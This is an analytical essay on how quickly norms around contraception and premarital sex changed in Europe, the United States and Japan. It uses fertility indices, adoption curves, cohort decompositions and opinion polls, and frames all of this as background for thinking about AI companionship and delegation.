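# How fast social norms changed around contraception and other intimate technologies, and what this suggests for AI companionship and delegation

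## What a norm is and how its speed of change is measured

Contraception is the deliberate prevention of pregnancy by a device, a drug, an operation or a way of having sex. In the United States, a federal law of 1873 classed contraceptives with obscene literature, but a century later the federal government was paying for family planning clinics. Demographers, economists and pollsters have counted who used contraception, asked who approved of it and dated the changes in law, so it is an unusually well-documented case of a technology entering private life despite a norm against it. The question of how fast norms change also applies to AI companionship and delegation to AI. AI companionship is the use of AI systems for friendship, emotional support or romance, whether or not they were sold for that purpose. Delegation is letting an AI system make a decision or carry out a task on a person's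 behalf. Whether contraception is any guide to these practices depends first on exactly what changed and how anyone could tell.

Birth control is far older than the pill. PBS's *Birth Control Before the Pill* traces withdrawal back to the Book of Genesis, and diaphragms and condoms were in use in the nineteenth century. The average American family shrank from 7.0 children in 1800 to 3.5 in 1900, according to the CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*, although doctors did not yet know when in the month a woman ovulates. In a 1978 national survey of 1,049 white women who were born between 1901 and 1910 and had been married, 71% had practised contraception, mostly with condoms, douching or withdrawal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first contraceptive pill, Enovid, in 1960. FDA historian Junod (1998) adds in *FDA's Approval of the First Oral Contraceptive,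 Enovid* that the same drug had first come before the agency in 1957, as a treatment for menstrual disorders and infertility.

### Norms, practice and approval

A social norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour, and people who breach it face disapproval or other social costs. *Low Fertility Around the World* (Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum, 2026) starts from a similar dictionary definition. For example, a doctor might have no private objection to fitting an unmarried patient with a diaphragm, but obey a norm against it because colleagues would shun any doctor who did it.

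UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, distinguishes descriptive norms from injunctive norms in its guidance. A descriptive norm is what people believe others do, as in "most couples on this street use contraception." An injunctive norm is what people believe others approve of, as in "my mother-in-law would be ashamed of me if she knew." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and to think it right, and their preference for conforming depends on both expectations.

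A norm can therefore outlive the opinions that supported it. The encyclopedia cites a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, though the landlords may also have overstated their own willingness. A norm that rests on mistaken beliefs about other people can give way abruptly once people discover the mistake, so a slow drift in private opinion may be a poor guide to when the norm will change.

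Most of the historical numbers measure practice or approval, which are simpler than norms. Practice is the share of a stated group that uses a technology or engages in a behaviour, such as the share of married women under 30 who take the pill. The figure can change a good deal with the group chosen. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) reports that in 1965 the pill was used by 41% of married women under 30 who were using any contraception, but by only 26% of all married women under 30, since many of those not using contraception were pregnant, had just given birth or wanted a child. Approval is the share of a stated group that says in a survey that the behaviour is acceptable, such as the share of adults who say it is acceptable for married couples to use birth control.

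To compare norms across countries, Nakakuni and colleagues use average survey answers as proxies. Their proxy for norms against birth control is the percentage of married or cohabiting women who, because of a religious prohibition, use no contraception and do not intend to. That figure mixes practice, intention and belief, and it does not measure what a woman thinks her neighbours would say. It is a reasonable proxy where nothing better exists, but measuring a norm also requires asking people what they believe others do and approve of.

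### Changed minds and changed populations

A birth cohort is the group of people born in the same year or span of years, such as the American women born between 1901 and 1910, who raised their families before the pill. Cohorts matter because a society's average view can shift without anyone changing their mind, as younger cohorts replace older ones. Firebaugh, in *Where does social change come from?*, points out that most discussion of public opinion overlooks this, and uses repeated surveys of American attitudes to gender roles from 1972 to 1988 to separate the effect of cohort replacement from that of people changing their minds.

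Cohort replacement changes a population's average view because older cohorts die and younger ones enter adulthood, as when grandparents who thought birth control sinful die and grandchildren who never thought so reach voting age. Within-cohort change occurs when the average view of the same cohort changes over time, as when women who condemned the pill at 30 accept it at 50. In an invented example, half of a country's adults in 1940 belong to an older cohort, of whom 30% approve of contraception, and half to a younger one, of whom 60% approve. Average approval is 45%. By 1965 the older cohort has died, and a new cohort with 80% approval makes up half of adults. Approval in the surviving cohort has risen to 66%, so the average is 73%. Replacement accounts for 25 points of the 28-point rise (half of the difference between 80 and 30), and within-cohort change accounts for the other 3 (half of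 the difference between 66 and 60).

A norm that changes only through generational replacement takes decades, because it can change no faster than people die and grow up. It can change faster if individuals change their minds. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, describes these as rival models. In one, individuals keep updating in response to their times, and in the other, they have settled dispositions and society changes by turnover. Newspaper reading is a clear example of turnover, since readers died and their grandchildren never took up the habit. Carter, in *Cohorts*, reports that US daily circulation fell from 1.24 papers per household in 1950 to 0.55 in 1998, and quotes the political scientist Robert Putnam's finding that virtually none of the fall came from individuals giving up newspapers.

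A period effect is a shift in a given year or era that affects all cohorts at once, such as a health scare that puts women of 20 and women of 40 off the pill in the same year. Period effects are hard to isolate because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year. Suppose an analyst models approval as *a* × age + *p* × year + *c* × birth year. Since age − year + birth year is always zero, the analyst can add any number to *a* and *c*, subtract it from *p*, and get the same prediction for every respondent, so the data cannot show which version is right. Morgan and Lee (2024) note in *A Rolling Panel Model of Cohort, Period, and Aging Effects* that following the same individuals in a conventional panel does not solve this problem. The analyst has to choose using an outside assumption, for example that ageing by itself does not change views on contraception. The simpler split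 into replacement and within-cohort change needs no such assumption, but only because it does not separate the effects of ageing from period effects.

A single survey is even weaker evidence of change. Early US censuses seem to show women leaving paid work from their mid-twenties on. But when Carter follows the same cohorts from census to census, no group of women born in the twentieth century shows a steady decline in paid work before age 55. The apparent decline came from comparing younger women with older women who had always worked less. Similarly, a poll in which older people disapprove of contraception more than younger people do is not evidence that people turn against it as they age.

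### Where the clock starts and stops

The measured speed of a norm's change depends on the start and end points chosen. For the pill, the start could be 1951, when the chemist Carl Djerassi synthesised one of its hormones; 1957, when Enovid went on sale for menstrual complaints; or 1960, when the FDA approved it as a contraceptive. It could also be the point of wide use, which came years later for single women than for wives. The end could be when most of a stated group uses the pill, when most people approve of it, or when the law allows it, which in the United States happened in 1965 for married couples and in 1972 for everyone else. Those dates alone give a range from five years (1960 to 1965) to 21 (1951 to 1972). For contraception in general, counting from the condoms and diaphragms of the nineteenth century gives a lag of at least two generations. The pill's lags are short partly because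 many of its users were switching from other methods and no longer had to overcome a norm against contraception.

A lag is the number of years between two dated events, or between the years when two series reach the same stated level. A gap is the difference in percentage points between two series in the same year. These invented figures track one population after a new contraceptive goes on sale.

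| Years since sale | Practice (%) | Approval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 30 | 70 | 50 |
| 40 | 75 | 62 |
| 50 | 76 | 70 |

On a graph with years along the bottom, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two curves, and the gap is the vertical distance. Practice reaches 50% in year 20 and approval reaches it in year 30, so the lag at that level is ten years. At 70% the lag is twenty years, from year 30 to year 50. The gap is 30 points in year 20 but only 6 in year 50. The lag therefore doubles while the gap almost closes, and approval could appear to be either falling further behind practice or catching up with it, depending on which measure is quoted. The lag can't be measured at 80% because neither series reaches that level. It also means little when the two series describe different groups, such as practice among wives under 45 and approval among all adults.

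In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn proposed a theory of such delays, which he called cultural lag. As Briggle and Mitcham summarise it in *Cultural Lag*, interdependent parts of a culture change at unequal rates, usually with inventions changing first, and a period of "maladjustment" lasts until customs and institutions adapt. Ogburn measured this lag in American law on industrial accidents. Most states had laws compensating injured workers by about 1915, but he judged that industry had made them necessary between 1850 and 1870, a lag of 45 to 65 years. He had no accident statistics for 1870, so he estimated about 3,500 deaths that year by applying a 1913 death rate to the 3.5 million men then in industrial jobs. He concluded that a compensation law in 1870 would hardly have been premature.

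The statute books show when that lag ended, but when it began depends on an opinion about when a law was needed. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects the whole hypothesis on similar grounds, calling it unmeasurable, unfalsifiable and committed in advance to a view of progress. That criticism seems right about "maladjustment" but too harsh about dates, which anyone can check.

The main objection to Ogburn's theory is that it assumes technology changes first. Ogburn did allow exceptions, such as early Buddhism in India, where religion drove the change. Briggle and Mitcham go further, arguing that culture often changes first and that the part that "lags" is not necessarily the part that should change. Contraception supports them to a fair degree. American families had halved in size before any modern method existed. In Goldin and Katz's chronology, the birth control campaigner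 Margaret Sanger persuaded the heiress Katharine McCormick in 1950 to fund research on a pill, ten years before one was approved, so people who had already rejected the norm paid for the technology. Ogburn's order better fits an earlier period, when condoms and diaphragms existed but the law restricted them. The CDC's *Margaret Sanger* treats birth control as the clearest case of a public health advance held back more by social factors than by a lack of technology. The number of years between dated events can describe both periods, as long as it isn't taken as evidence of what caused the change.

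### What people hid and whom surveys left out

All of this assumes that the counts are accurate, and a norm against a behaviour also distorts the count of it. Among women born between 1901 and 1910, 4% reported a contraceptive sterilisation, but the CDC notes that 28% had surgery before age 50 that left them infertile. Some of those operations were done for purely medical reasons. We don't know how many, so the true rate of contraceptive sterilisation could be several times the reported one.

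Before the pill was approved as a contraceptive in 1960, women could get it as a treatment for menstrual disorders. The label on Enovid had to warn that the drug prevented ovulation, and according to Case Western Reserve University, more than 500,000 American women were using it as a contraceptive by 1959. A count of prescriptions would have recorded them as patients with menstrual disorders. Goldin and Katz describe how single women later told doctors that they were engaged or that their periods were irregular. Concealment continued after the 1960s. *Contraceptive failure rates*, an analysis of a large US survey from 1995, had to correct its estimates with a separate survey of abortion patients because women in the main survey under-reported abortions. The correction was sizeable, since a quarter of the roughly 2.2 million conceptions that followed a contraceptive failure ended in abortion.

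Other people were never asked. The 1970 National Fertility Survey, a major source on American contraception, left out unmarried women. Its directors, Charles Westoff and Norman Ryder, wrote that ideally it would include all women of reproductive age, but that the problems of asking never-married girls such questions "have deterred us". The federal survey series that began in 1973 did not include all women regardless of marital status until 1982. The 1978 interviews covered only white women.

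These faults bias the measured lag in opposite directions. Suppose one in four users in the invented population above denies being a user. Recorded practice then reaches 50% only when true practice is about 67%, around year 28, and the measured lag between majority practice and majority approval shrinks from ten years to less than two. If stigma then fades and users begin to admit their use, practice will appear to surge when they have only become more candid. Leaving out single women lengthens the measured lag for the pill, because wives took it up first and a survey of wives therefore overstates early use among women as a whole.

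Retrospective surveys can recover much of what the early surveys left out, because memory holds up well over a decade or more, at least for the pill. Goldin and Katz compared what women recalled in 1987 with what women born at about the same time had told interviewers in the 1970s. Of women born in 1952, 33% recalled taking the pill before age 20; of 19-year-olds interviewed in 1971, 34% said they had taken it. For women born in 1957, the figures were 48% in retrospect and 51% in a 1976 survey. The comparison would miss women who hid their use both times.

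## Adoption records: how fast contraceptive use spread

European couples were limiting the size of their families decades before modern contraceptives were widely available. The longest records of adoption are therefore birth counts, from which demographers infer that couples had begun to practise birth control.

### Europe before modern methods

In the 1960s and 1970s the demographer Ansley Coale and colleagues at Princeton University compiled fertility records for the provinces of Europe, and Coale and Susan Watkins summed up the results in 1986. Brown and Guinnane (2003), in *Two Statistical Problems in the Princeton Project on the European Fertility Transition*, describe the project's main measure, an index of marital fertility called Ig. It compares births to married women with the births those women would have had at the rates of the Hutterites, a North American religious community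 with very high and well-documented fertility:

Ig = B / (M₁G₁ + M₂G₂ + …)

B is the number of births to married women, M₁ is the number of married women in the youngest age group, G₁ is the Hutterite birth rate at that age, and so on for the older groups. If the married women of a province had 7,200 births, and the same number of Hutterite women of the same ages would have had 10,000, the province's Ig is 0.72. That was about the average before the decline, though provinces ranged from 0.5 to nearly 1. Coale attributed the differences to breastfeeding habits and how long spouses spent apart, not to deliberate birth control.

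The project dated the start of a province's decline to when Ig, the index of marital fertility, had fallen by 10%, for example from 0.72 to 0.65. Coale chose that threshold because marital fertility never recovered after falling that far. By that date, enough couples were limiting births to lower the province's overall figure, though this could be long before most couples were doing so.

Spolaore and Wacziarg (2022), in *Fertility and Modernity*, used these dates for 771 regions in 25 countries. The average date is 1899, with a standard deviation of 25 years. The earliest regions, all French, had started by 1830, and the last, Las Palmas in the Canary Islands, started in 1945. Just over half of Europe's provinces started between 1890 and 1920. Coale's group thought these dates were too close together for provinces with such different economies, and concluded that a new idea had spread from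 place to place.

If an idea was spreading, it should have reached culturally similar places first. Spolaore and Wacziarg tested this by counting the branches of the language tree that separated each region's traditional dialect from Parisian French, on a scale from 0 to 10 where Italian scores 6. Among regions of the same country, and allowing for geography, the fertility decline began about 2.2 years later for each extra branch, so a region at the maximum distance started about 22 years after a French-speaking one. Distance from English, the language of the first industrial country, had a smaller effect, which vanished once they also controlled for literacy, urbanisation, population density and distance from coalfields.

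Literacy was almost the same in French-speaking Liège (59%) and Dutch-speaking Bruges (61%) in 1880, but fertility began to fall in Liège in 1875 and in Bruges only in 1905. In Barcelona, where people spoke a language close to French, fertility began to fall 60 years earlier than in Bilbao in the Basque Country. An earlier study by Ron Lesthaeghe matched 70 French-speaking Belgian villages with Dutch-speaking neighbours in similar economic conditions. Fertility fell first in the French-speaking village in 62 of the pairs, and on average it did so 20 years earlier.

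The dates are open to doubt. Guinnane, Okun and Trussell, in *What Do We Know About the Timing of Fertility Transitions in Europe?*, argue that Ig can miss the start of a decline. For example, if a tenth of a province's couples halve their births, Ig falls by only 5%, and the province does not yet count as having started. Brown and Guinnane add that the Princeton provinces were too big. The average Prussian one had more than 900,000 people, and studies of much smaller districts in Prussia and Bavaria found a clear role for the economic and social forces that the project had played down. They say this does not prove the project's other country studies wrong. The near-simultaneity of the declines looks like a weaker finding than the language gap, which dating errors could explain only if they differed systematically between neighbours who spoke different languages.

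It is less clear what spread across the language border. Most of these couples must have relied on withdrawal or abstinence, neither of which was new. This suggests that permission spread more than knowledge did, but Spolaore and Wacziarg do not claim to separate the two. In their model, a couple weighs the benefit of children (*b*) against the cost of raising them (*c*), and incurs a penalty (*s*) for each birth it avoids. The penalty can represent stigma or the difficulty of learning and using a method. The couple's best number of children is (*b* + *s*)/*c*, up to the natural maximum.

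Suppose *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and the natural maximum is eight children. With a penalty of 5, the formula gives nine, so the couple has the maximum of eight. They still have eight if the penalty falls to 4. The family shrinks only if the penalty falls below 4, and with no penalty they have four children. A norm against birth control could therefore weaken for years before the birth records showed any change.

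### The pill in the United States

The pill spread among American wives in less than a decade. In 1965, five years after FDA approval, 26% of wives under 30 were using it, or 41% of those using any contraception. These figures imply that about 63% of wives under 30 were using some method. According to Goldin and Katz, pill use among married women peaked around 1967.

Ryder and Westoff of the National Fertility Survey called the 1960s a "contraceptive revolution". The economist Gary Becker objected that American births had fallen almost as fast in the 1920s, without the pill. *Two Twentieth Century Fertility Transitions* (Bailey, Guldi and Hershbein, 2012) reviews this long dispute and confirms that the two declines were similar in size, but it also finds differences. Women who reached childbearing age after 1960 were more likely to have exactly two children, and they had sex earlier but gave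 birth later. Because so many wives were only switching from another method, the pill's spread among single women is a closer parallel to a technology that makes a disapproved behaviour easier.

The pill spread later among young single women, partly because before the late 1960s no state let doctors prescribe it to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent. By 1976 a large share of single women aged 18 and 19 had taken it, but the exact share depends on which of them are counted in the denominator.

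| Single women aged 18–19 in 1976 | Had ever taken the pill |
|---|---|
| Those who had ever used contraception | 73% |
| Those who had ever had sex | 60% |
| All | 30% |

All three figures describe the same group of women. About half had had sex and about 41% had ever used contraception, so the pill could be the most common method among users even though seven in ten single women of that age had never taken it. The 73% shows how the pill compared with condoms and other methods, and the 30% shows how common it was to have taken it. Neither should be plotted on the same curve as the 41% for young wives in 1965, because that figure counts only wives who were taking the pill when interviewed, while the 1976 figures include anyone who had ever taken it, even a teenager who had tried it for a month in 1974.

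Goldin and Katz tracked contraceptive use among single women with surveys from the 1980s in which women recalled when they had started. They concentrated on college graduates who had no child before 23. About 10% of those born in 1945 first took the pill between the ages of 18 and 20, compared with 30% of those born in 1950. A second survey, which asked about family planning services and left out women who had married before 22, shows a similar rise. In that survey, 5% of the women born between 1943 and 1948 first used such services at 18 or 19, compared with 27% of those born in 1956. Goldin and Katz date the take-off in use at college age to women born around 1948, who turned 20 in 1968. The pill data isolate single women less well than the second survey does, because about a quarter of the childless women in the older cohorts had married by 22.

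Pill use has since fallen, but contraception has remained common and the old norm has not returned. *Current Contraceptive Status Among Females Ages 15–49* (Daniels and Abma, 2025) reports that 54.3% of American women of those ages were using contraception in 2022–2023. The pill was used by 11.4% of women, or about 21% of those using contraception. Almost as many women (10.5%) had an implant or an intrauterine device, and slightly more (11.5%) had been sterilised.

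### A speed from two points

New practices often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of people to convert. The usual formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

*P* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

*P* is the share who have adopted by time *t*, *K* is the ceiling at which adoption stops, *r* is the growth rate, and *m* is the time at which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Rearranging gives ln(*P*/(*K* − *P*)) = *r*(*t* − *m*), which is a straight line in *t*, so two points are enough to find *r* and *m* if *K* is given.

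The two data points are the shares of college graduates who first took the pill between ages 18 and 20, which were 10% for those born in 1945 and 30% for those born in 1950. If the ceiling is 100%, the left side of the equation is ln(10/90) = −2.20 for the 1945 cohort and ln(30/70) = −0.85 for the 1950 cohort. It rises by 1.35 in five years, so *r* is 0.27 a year. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling always takes (2 × ln 9)/*r* years, which here is 4.39/0.27, or 16.3 years.

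Lower ceilings give quite different answers from the same two points.

| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate per year | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Predicted use, women born in 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.27 | 16.3 | 62% |
| 60% | 0.32 | 13.7 | 50% |
| 40% | 0.44 | 10.0 | 39% |
| 35% | 0.54 | 8.1 | 35% |

Every row fits both points exactly, so choosing between the ceilings requires data from later cohorts. Goldin and Katz found that after the 1950 cohort, all further growth in use before age 21 came from women who started before 18. First use between 18 and 20 had therefore stopped rising at about 30%, partly because women who started before 18 could no longer be counted as starting between 18 and 20. A forecaster who assumed that everyone would eventually adopt would have been off by a factor of two. Use at any age before 21 kept rising, to about 35% for women born in 1952. A low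 ceiling also makes adoption look fast. With a ceiling of 35%, the eight years cover the rise from 3.5% of women to 31.5%.

Fertility decline spread across Europe several times more slowly. Spolaore and Wacziarg find that the share of regions where the decline had started also follows a logistic curve. On such a curve, a standard deviation of 25 years in start dates corresponds to a growth rate of 0.073 per year, which means the share took about 60 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The ceiling here is clearly 100%, because the decline eventually started in every region.

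They also argue that the S-shape is evidence of social influence, since adoption would slow down from the beginning if each region simply adopted after its own random delay. That seems too strong, because the curve would also be S-shaped if regions had reached some necessary level of schooling or child survival at dates bunched around 1900, without influencing one another. The language results are much better evidence of influence than the curve.

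### Japan, where the pill stayed rare

Use of modern contraceptives has stayed low in Japan. *Why modern contraceptive methods are not widely used in Japan* (Hirayama, 2022) reports that the country was the last member of the United Nations to license the pill as a contraceptive, in 1999. The health ministry had licensed stronger versions for period pain in the late 1950s, but in 1964 it dropped its plan to license the pill for contraception. Opponents feared another drug disaster like thalidomide and worried about young women's sexual behaviour, and groups of doctors, midwives and family planners also objected. In 1974 the prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, told parliament that the pill was not approved for contraception but that the law did not forbid using it that way.

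Doctors and family planning groups had switched from opposing the pill to supporting it by 1985, when they petitioned for trials of a milder version. The ministry postponed a decision in 1992, saying the pill might reduce condom use and spread HIV, and in 1998 its advisory council called for more study of hormonal effects. The following year the ministry licensed Viagra within six months. Feminists, female politicians and the foreign press pointed out the contrast, and the ministry approved the pill two months later.

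Very few Japanese women then took the pill. The figures below come from Hirayama, CBS News' *Japanese Women Shun The Pill*, The Japan Times' *Birth control pill still unpopular in Japan* (2009) and NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research.

| Year | On the pill | Stated group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.0% | Married women | Hirayama |
| 1977 | 3.3% | Married women | Hirayama |
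| 2004 | 1.3% | Women aged 15–49 | CBS News |
| 2006 | 1.8% | Women aged 16–49 | The Japan Times |
| 2008 | 3% | Women aged 16–49 | The Japan Times |
| 2014 | 3% | Women aged 16–49 | NEJM Journal Watch |
| 2016 | 2.9% | Women using contraception | Hirayama |

The figures cover different groups, and one group appears to be mislabeled. The 2014 summary also reports that 83% of all women aged 16–49 used condoms, which is hard to believe unless the survey counted only women who were using contraception. But the figures don't show rapid adoption with any choice of denominator. A logistic curve through the 2006 and 2008 figures, with a ceiling of 100%, would have predicted about 13% by 2014.

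Several obstacles remained after licensing. Women still needed a doctor's prescription, and until 2005 the guidelines recommended a series of tests, including an internal examination. The pill cost 3,000 to 4,000 yen a month, which health insurance did not cover. Women who had used the pill before 1999 had taken the stronger versions, so its reputation for side effects came partly from experience. Demand had also been weak beforehand. In newspaper polls, 13.1% of women in 1996 and 7.2% in 1998 said they would use the pill if it became available.

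Japanese couples had other ways to limit births. Parliament legalised abortion in 1948 and extended it to economic hardship a year later. From the 1950s the family planning movement, which the ministry had encouraged but not funded, supported itself by selling condoms. Japan thus accepted birth control but passed over the pill. Pill use varies a good deal even among countries where it has been on sale for decades. UN figures for married women in 2011, which NEJM Journal Watch quotes, put pill use at 1% in Japan, 16% in the United States, 28% in the United Kingdom and 41% in France.

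South Korea may be a milder case. The Asia Business Daily's *Reliance on Withdrawal and Calendar Methods Persists* reports a 2025 survey in which only 38.3% of women in their twenties and thirties used modern contraception. Such comparisons depend on which methods count as modern. Hirayama classes condoms as traditional, while the UN classes them as modern, so modern methods in Japan are either rare or the norm depending on the definition used.

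### Use without approval

A couple may adopt a practice they think is wrong, or approve of its result but not the practice itself. Swedish fertility fell from 4.2 children per woman before the 1880s to fewer than two in the 1930s. In *Voluntary Associations and Net Fertility During the Swedish Demographic Transition*, Junkka (2018) found that the link between membership of voluntary associations and smaller families was strongest for the free churches, Protestant congregations outside the state church. These churches presented small families as respectable, but they promoted abstinence and did not condone contraceptives. Someone with only the birth records might well mistake their members for early supporters of contraception.

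Some single American women got the pill by pretending to be engaged, while the norm against unmarried women using it still held. Goldin and Katz point out that prescriptions ran out, so a woman had to repeat the lie regularly. The adoption figures include these women alongside wives whose doctors had suggested the pill. They also include Catholics who took it after the pope forbade it in 1968, whether or not they agreed with the ruling.

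Refusal is just as ambiguous. In the Japanese polls of the 1990s, 54% of women said they would not use the pill, and 72% of those women gave its safety as the reason. Women who fear blood clots and women who fear disgrace both count as non-users, and researchers can tell them apart only by asking what they find acceptable.

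## Repeated opinion surveys: approval, generations and reversals

Most Americans supported access to birth control well before the pill existed. In 1937, 73% told Gallup that government health clinics should provide it to married people who wanted it, according to Conscience's *A Half Century of Defiance* (2018), a pollster's article in a magazine for Catholics who dissent from the Church's ban. The Saturday Evening Post's *The 150-Year Battle Over Birth Control* cites a 1943 Fortune magazine poll in which nearly 85% of women thought all married women should have access to it. About seven in ten white wives born between 1901 and 1910 practised contraception at some point. Practice and support for access had therefore probably both passed 50% among married couples by the time regular polling began, so the polls cannot show which passed it first.

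### Access, use and what other people think

Gallup asked about clinics for married people until the 1940s, and from 1959 it asked whether birth control information should be available to anyone who wants it. *Public Opinion Regarding Various Forms of Sexual Behavior* (Taylor and Smith, 1978) compiles the results of both questions. The General Social Survey (GSS), which has interviewed national samples of American adults since 1972, later adopted the second question. The February 1965 figure below comes from *What's next?* (2022), a blog post based on the Roper Center's poll archive. The 1983 figure comes from *Trends in Attitudes on Sexual and Reproductive Issues* (Smith, 1985).

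| Year | Question | In favour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | Clinics for married people | 73% | Conscience |
| 1940 | Clinics for married people | 69% | Taylor and Smith |
| 1947 | Clinics for married people | 64% | Taylor and Smith |
| 1959 | Information for anyone | 72% | Taylor and Smith |
| 1962 | Information for anyone | 72% | Taylor and Smith |
| 1963 | Information for anyone | 74% | Taylor and Smith |
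| 1965 | Information for anyone | 82% | *What's next?* |
| 1974 | Information for anyone | 91% | Taylor and Smith |
| 1983 | Information for anyone | 92% | Smith |

Support for clinics fell by nine points between 1937 and 1947. The apparent recovery by 1959 means little because the question had changed. On the new question, support did not change in the pill's first two years on sale as a contraceptive, and most of the rise came between 1963 and 1974.

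Both questions are about access, and a person can want something to be available and still think it wrong. The February 1965 poll also asked people in what situations they would approve of using birth control. Only 70% named one, 18% said there were none, and the rest had no answer. Support for access also depended on who would receive it and whether they would get information or contraceptives. In 1977, 91% of adults favoured birth control information for anyone who wanted it and 82% favoured it for teenagers, but only 56% favoured giving teenagers contraceptives.

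In 1965, Gallup asked whether most Catholics would like their Church to change its position on birth control. This question comes closer to measuring a norm because it concerned other people's views. Among Catholics, 65% thought most would like a change and 20% did not. The majority was narrowly right, according to a Harris poll from the same year, quoted in Conscience, in which 52% of Catholics wanted the Church to allow contraceptives, 15% wanted it to keep the ban, and 33% were unsure. These polls show no sign of the pluralistic ignorance found among the landlords of 1972, who underestimated how many others shared their tolerance. Catholics and Protestants were never more than two points apart on access to birth control information in the GSS between 1974 and 1983.

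Around 1960, interviewers in Britain questioned about 2,350 men and women who had married since the First World War. At most 50% of those who married in the 1920s favoured birth control without qualification, compared with as many as 70% of those who married in the 1950s. Approval rose from one marriage cohort (people who married in the same decade) to the next among both sexes and in every occupational class and religious group. Use was about as common as approval. Of the couples who married in the 1940s, 73% used birth control, and 70% of more recent couples had already started.

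These British figures come from a single survey, so they cannot show whether couples who married in the 1920s had since changed their minds.

### Sex before marriage: a lag of 15 years?

Sex before marriage is a better test of whether approval follows practice, because much of the change in opinion happened after regular surveys had begun. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2008) is a draft paper that models why attitudes trail behaviour. It estimates that 6% of American women in 1900 would have had premarital sex by age 19. By 1968 about 40% of 19-year-old women had, but only 15% of women had a permissive attitude towards it. In 1983 the figures were 73% and 45%.

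Approval in 1983 was just above the level practice had reached in 1968, which suggests a lag of about 15 years. If both rose at a steady rate between those years, practice gained 2.2 points a year and would have reached 45% in 1970, nearly 13 years before approval did. The gap between them grew only slightly, from 25 points in 1968 to 28 in 1983.

The lag depends heavily on what counts as approval. Gallup asked whether premarital sex was wrong or not, while the GSS offered four answers: always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, and not wrong at all. The table compares three possible measures of approval with the practice of 19-year-old women. The practice figures for 1972 and 1973 are read off the same straight line.

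| Measure of approval | Year | Approval | Practice at 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a permissive attitude | 1983 | 45% | 73% |
| Adults who did not call it wrong (Gallup) | 1973 | 52% | 51% |
| Adults who did not call it always wrong (GSS) | 1972 | 65% | 49% |

Approval is 28 points below practice in the first row, equal to it in the second and 16 points above it in the third. The last two approval figures are upper limits, since they include people who gave no opinion, and people who answer "almost always wrong" can hardly be said to approve. Even so, a 15-year lag depends on one of the stricter definitions of approval.

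The practice figures also cover only 19-year-olds, while the approval figures average women of all ages, many of whom grew up when premarital sex was much rarer. In 1968, 40% of 19-year-old women, who were born around 1949, had had premarital sex. In the 1972 GSS, the same share of Americans born between 1940 and 1955 said it was not wrong at all. Approval in that generation therefore lagged practice by at most four years, and may not have lagged at all, since the GSS has no data from before 1972.

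That comparison is rough, because the opinion figure includes men, who are more permissive on average, and because many of these women first had premarital sex after 19. But it suggests that much of the 15-year lag is a difference between what young women did and what their elders thought, and that few of the young women disapproved of their own behaviour for that long.

### Changed minds first, new generations later

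Cohort replacement was not the main reason that support for birth control information grew. Taylor and Smith broke down the answers by birth cohort.

| Born | In favour, 1959 | In favour, 1974 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1907 | 66% | 80% | +14 |
| 1908–1924 | 73% | 88% | +15 |
| 1925–1939 | 81% | 93% | +12 |
| 1940–1955 | – | 96% | – |
| All adults | 72% | 91% | +19 |

The linear decomposition that Firebaugh applied to attitudes on gender roles splits such a rise into two parts. It starts by fitting this equation to the answers from all the surveys:

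approval = *a* + *b*₁ × survey year + *b*₂ × birth year

Here *b*₁ is the yearly change within cohorts, and *b*₂ is the difference between people born a year apart who answer in the same survey. The two contributions to the overall change are then:

within-cohort change = *b*₁ × years between the surveys

cohort replacement = *b*₂ × change in the average birth year of adults

The three cohorts present in both surveys became an average of 13.7 points more favourable in 15 years, so *b*₁ is about 0.91. People born between 1925 and 1939 were 15 points more favourable than the oldest cohort in 1959 and 13 points more favourable in 1974. If those two cohorts were born about 35 years apart on average, *b*₂ is about 0.4. If the average age of adults stayed the same, their average birth year moved forward by 15 years.

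Within-cohort change then contributes 0.91 × 15 = 13.7 points, and replacement contributes 0.4 × 15 = 6 points. The total of 19.7 is close to the actual rise of 19. About 70% of the rise therefore came from people changing their minds, including people who were over 50 in 1959. The straight-line assumption becomes less accurate as approval nears 100%, where the younger cohorts have little room left to rise, but only a large error would reverse the result.

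In 1959 better-educated people within each cohort were also more in favour of making information available, but Taylor and Smith found that this difference disappeared as support spread. Tolerance of premarital sex followed a similar course over a longer period. *Cohort Changes in the Social Distribution of Tolerant Sexual Attitudes* (2016) compares 86 birth cohorts, from about 1900 to 1985, and finds that the link between high social status and tolerance first strengthened and then weakened. This fits a norm that loosened first among people of higher status and later among everyone else. A survey taken halfway through this change would show a class divide that an observer could easily mistake for lasting polarisation.

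Opinion on premarital sex initially changed much faster than generational turnover can explain. The share of Americans who told Gallup it was wrong fell from 68% in 1969 to 48% in 1973. Even on the very generous assumptions that a fifth of the adults polled in 1973 had been too young for the 1969 poll and that none of them thought premarital sex wrong, the figure would still have been about 54% if everyone else had kept the same opinion. On more realistic assumptions (an eighth of adults were new, and a quarter of them thought it wrong), newcomers explain only about 5 of the 20 points. Most of the fall must have come from people who changed their minds within four years, or at least changed what they were willing to tell an interviewer.

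After the early 1970s, opinion changed more slowly, and mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. Smith (1992), in *Attitudes Towards Sexual Permissiveness*, calculated what opinion would have been if the mix of birth cohorts had stayed as it was in the 1970s.

| Share calling premarital sex "always wrong" | 1970s | Early 1980s | Early 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 32.0% | 28.1% | 26.2% |
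| With the 1970s mix of cohorts | 32.0% | 33.6% | 34.0% |

Disapproval fell by 5.8 points, but without population turnover it would have risen by 2 points. People already in the population became slightly stricter while the country as a whole became more permissive.

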